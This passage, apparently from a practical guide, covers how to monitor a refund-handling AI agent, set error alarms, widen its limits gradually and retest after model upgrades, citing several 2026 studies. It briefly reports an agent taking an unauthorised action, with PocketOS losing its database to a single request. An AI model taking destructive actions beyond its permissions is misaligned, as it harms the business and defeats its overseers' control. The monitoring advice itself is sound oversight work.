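Chatrath and colleagues leave monitoring outside READY's scope, so a company has to choose its own warning signs. These are reasonable ones for the refund agent:

| Sign | Possible cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| More errors in the random sample | A new kind of case, or changed data | Send more cases to a person |
| Confident answers fail as often as doubtful ones | The confidence score has stopped working | Review every case until a new test |
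| Reviewers catch fewer planted errors | Too many cases, or subtler errors | Give the agent fewer cases |
| Steps or cost per case jump | A broken tool or a loop | Lower the step limit and pass long runs to staff |
| The agent takes an action that nobody authorised | A gap in its permissions | Remove that action at once |

An unauthorised action should trigger a response the first time it happens. PocketOS lost its database to a single request, so waiting for a trend would have been pointless.

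For ordinary errors, the company needs a trigger that doesn't go off every week by chance. Suppose the agent normally gets 2% of refunds wrong and staff check a random 200 a week, finding about four errors on average. Nine or more would turn up by chance in about one week a year, so nine is a sensible trigger. If the true error rate doubled to 4%, the trigger would go off in about 41% of weeks, so the company would probably notice within a few weeks. A larger sample would detect the change sooner.

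A company can narrow the agent's limits without switching it off, for example by raising the confidence threshold for a week. This takes some of the reviewers' time, and the company can lower the threshold again if the alarm was false. It is therefore reasonable to narrow the limits on fairly weak evidence and to require much stronger evidence before widening them.

### What justifies wider limits

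If the company wants to raise the refund cap from $50 to $100, thousands of correct refunds below $50 are only weak evidence that the agent will handle larger ones correctly, because those may involve different products, more fraud and more complicated disputes. The agent should first propose refunds between $50 and $100 while a person decides each one. That person should decide some of them before seeing the proposal, because a high approval rate can also mean that reviewers are approving proposals without reading them.

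If the agent makes no more than 12 errors in 400 such cases, and none of the errors is serious, the company could raise the cap and keep checking a random tenth of cases. It should make one change at a time. If it raises the cap, switches the model and halves the reviews in the same week, it won't know which change caused the next problem.

Agents with more freedom should also meet a higher standard, as Rabanser and colleagues recommend. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but it is unacceptable when nobody checks its output.

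If a company keeps testing inadequate policies, one will eventually pass by luck. If each of five inadequate policies has a 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes is 23%. READY therefore requires unseen test cases whenever someone changes a policy after looking at the results.

No realistic test is large enough to measure the risk of very rare disasters. To be 95% confident that an agent causes a disaster in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, a company needs about 30,000 test cases without one. If a single error could ruin the business or injure somebody, a good test result isn't enough reason to remove the hard limit that prevents it.

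### Why a model upgrade needs a new test

Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed found that a newer model can break a system built around an older one, even if the newer model is better overall. One team (C10) therefore runs old models alongside newer ones. Teams that had considered training a model on their own data also worried about upgrades, because they would have to repeat the training for each new version.

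An upgrade can raise a model's average score while making it worse at some tasks. For *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions, 50 times each. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score rose on all three benchmarks. It rose by 1.9 points on the instruction-following benchmark, but the success rate on 8.3% of that benchmark's questions was clearly lower, by at least 20 points. Routine work would probably show smaller changes, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models gave mixed results. But a company whose most common request was among those that got worse would have a worse system after the upgrade.

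Some of the changes involve only format. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but hardly at all when the marking ignored small differences in format. A person might not notice such differences, but they may break a program that expects an exact format. In a small manual check of Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that one version wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python and another wrapped its answers in extra data.

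The review threshold may not carry over to a new model either. In the clinical audits, some Gemini models gave 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values and could qualify at the 76% target only if a person reviewed every case. A rule such as "review everything below 90% confidence" can therefore send a very different share of cases to people after an upgrade, even if the new model is equally accurate.

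READY has a useful rule for how much of the test to repeat:

| What changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| The target, the cost of review or the assumption about reviewers | Recalculate from the saved results |
| The definition of success | Mark the saved runs again, if they contain the necessary evidence |
| The model, instructions, tools or kind of case | Run the agent again and repeat the whole test |

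In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) at the software company Verint describe replacing the model in a system that answers questions for call-centre staff and handles 5.3 million chats a month. They say the company has had to replace models roughly every 12 months as providers retire them. They first dropped two candidates that couldn't reliably produce the required format, then compared the rest with the old model, Claude 3 Haiku, on correctness, the share of "I don't know" answers, speed and style.

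A second model judged correctness, and Casey and colleagues checked it against human markers. On the company's own questions, it accepted about 90% of right answers but also about 38% of wrong ones. A simple correction for this is:

true share right = (share accepted − F) ÷ (T − F)

T is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and F is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the judge accepts 70% of answers, about 61% are actually right. This estimate is rough because it relies on 55 hand-marked answers, and F could plausibly be from 19% to 58%. Casey and colleagues used a more elaborate method that carries this uncertainty into the final comparison.

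The main replacement, Qwen3-32B, was cheaper and answered more questions correctly, and the old instructions worked well on most of the new models. Verint knew the replacement was better because it had tested it. Upgrades don't always break things, and a company that never upgrades misses improvements like these.

For an agent that takes actions, the new model should go through all four stages again under the old limits, with the old model ready to take over. The company should list the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and run each several times, since a single failure may be due to chance. If the failures are all of one kind, the company can send cases of that kind to a person or keep using the old model for them.

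Keeping the old model only delays the move to a new one. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined what happened to open-source programs when providers shut models down. Some features stopped working. In 14 of 180 confirmed migrations the failure was silent, because the program turned the error into an apology, an empty result or a fixed answer. One program that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Developers described something breaking in 48% of the changes they made after a shutdown and 29% of those made before it. Part of that gap must come from developers who acted only because something had already broken, but the gap is still a good reason to start testing a replacement as soon as the provider announces the shutdown date.
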